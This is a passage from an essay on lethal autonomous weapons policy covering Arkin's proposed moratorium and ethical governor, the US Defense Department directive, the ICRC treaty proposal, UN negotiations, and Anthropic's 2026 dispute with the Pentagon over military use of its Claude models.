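### A moratorium with no finishing line

Arkin's policy proposals are more cautious than his forecasts. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supported the moratorium that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had recommended in April 2013. In 2015 he again backed a moratorium on developing and deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they could protect civilians better than human soldiers do. He does not oppose a ban if that goal proves out of reach, but he considers a preemptive ban premature and probably unenforceable, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

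After the moratorium, he would introduce robots gradually and only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Soldiers would work beside the robots and could override them.

This position is reasonable, but it leaves out the test that would end the moratorium. Somebody would have to measure how often soldiers fire unlawfully on a given mission, and the 2006 survey does not contain that figure. If the rate were one engagement in 1,000, testers would again need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and would have to run them during a moratorium on development. Arkin names no body that would set the standard or check the results, so each army would presumably decide for itself when its robots had passed.

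### Where governments have put the limits

A state can place limits in a weapon's software, in orders on how people use it, or in a law that bans it. So far, governments have relied mainly on orders.

The United States issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Human Rights Watch (2013) described it as any country's first announced policy on fully autonomous weapons, and Arkin thought it amounted to a "quasi-moratorium". The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023. Under the new version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions to the review include weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles under human supervision. The directive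 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

One of the directive's requirements is close to a governor. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's intent, and if it can't, it must stop or consult its operator. This constraint is built into the machine, but it concerns time and location, which software can check. The directive leaves distinction and proportionality to the people who use the weapon.

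In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. States could use other autonomous weapons only with human supervision and with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. A governor could help to enforce some of these limits, but the treaty would still prohibit a weapon that targets people, however well its governor performed.

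States have discussed the matter at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Ninety-four states attended the April 2016 meeting, which recommended a formal group of governmental experts. By the end of 2016, 19 states had called for a preemptive ban. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly appealed for a treaty by the end of 2026. The convention's members also told the group in 2023 to work out the elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be binding, and to report to the Review Conference due in November 2026.

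The convention works by consensus, so a single state can prevent it from opening treaty negotiations. The General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution for further talks on autonomous weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could therefore attract many signatures without binding the armies most likely to use such weapons.

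In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude language models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which was already using the models, wanted a contract that permitted every lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Like Arkin, he wanted to wait until the technology was good enough.

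On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

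Each side had a point. A supplier is outside the chain of command, so it can hold to a limit that commanders want to remove. Arkin's governor offers no such protection against the force that owns it. But nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself, and a department that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another.

No armed force has publicly said that it fields a governor like Arkin's. Forces already use weapons with programmed boundaries and lists of permitted targets, and DARPA's ASIMOV programme is studying how to measure readiness for harder decisions. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would adopt his design. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers finish such a project, "hand it in, and get little or no feedback".
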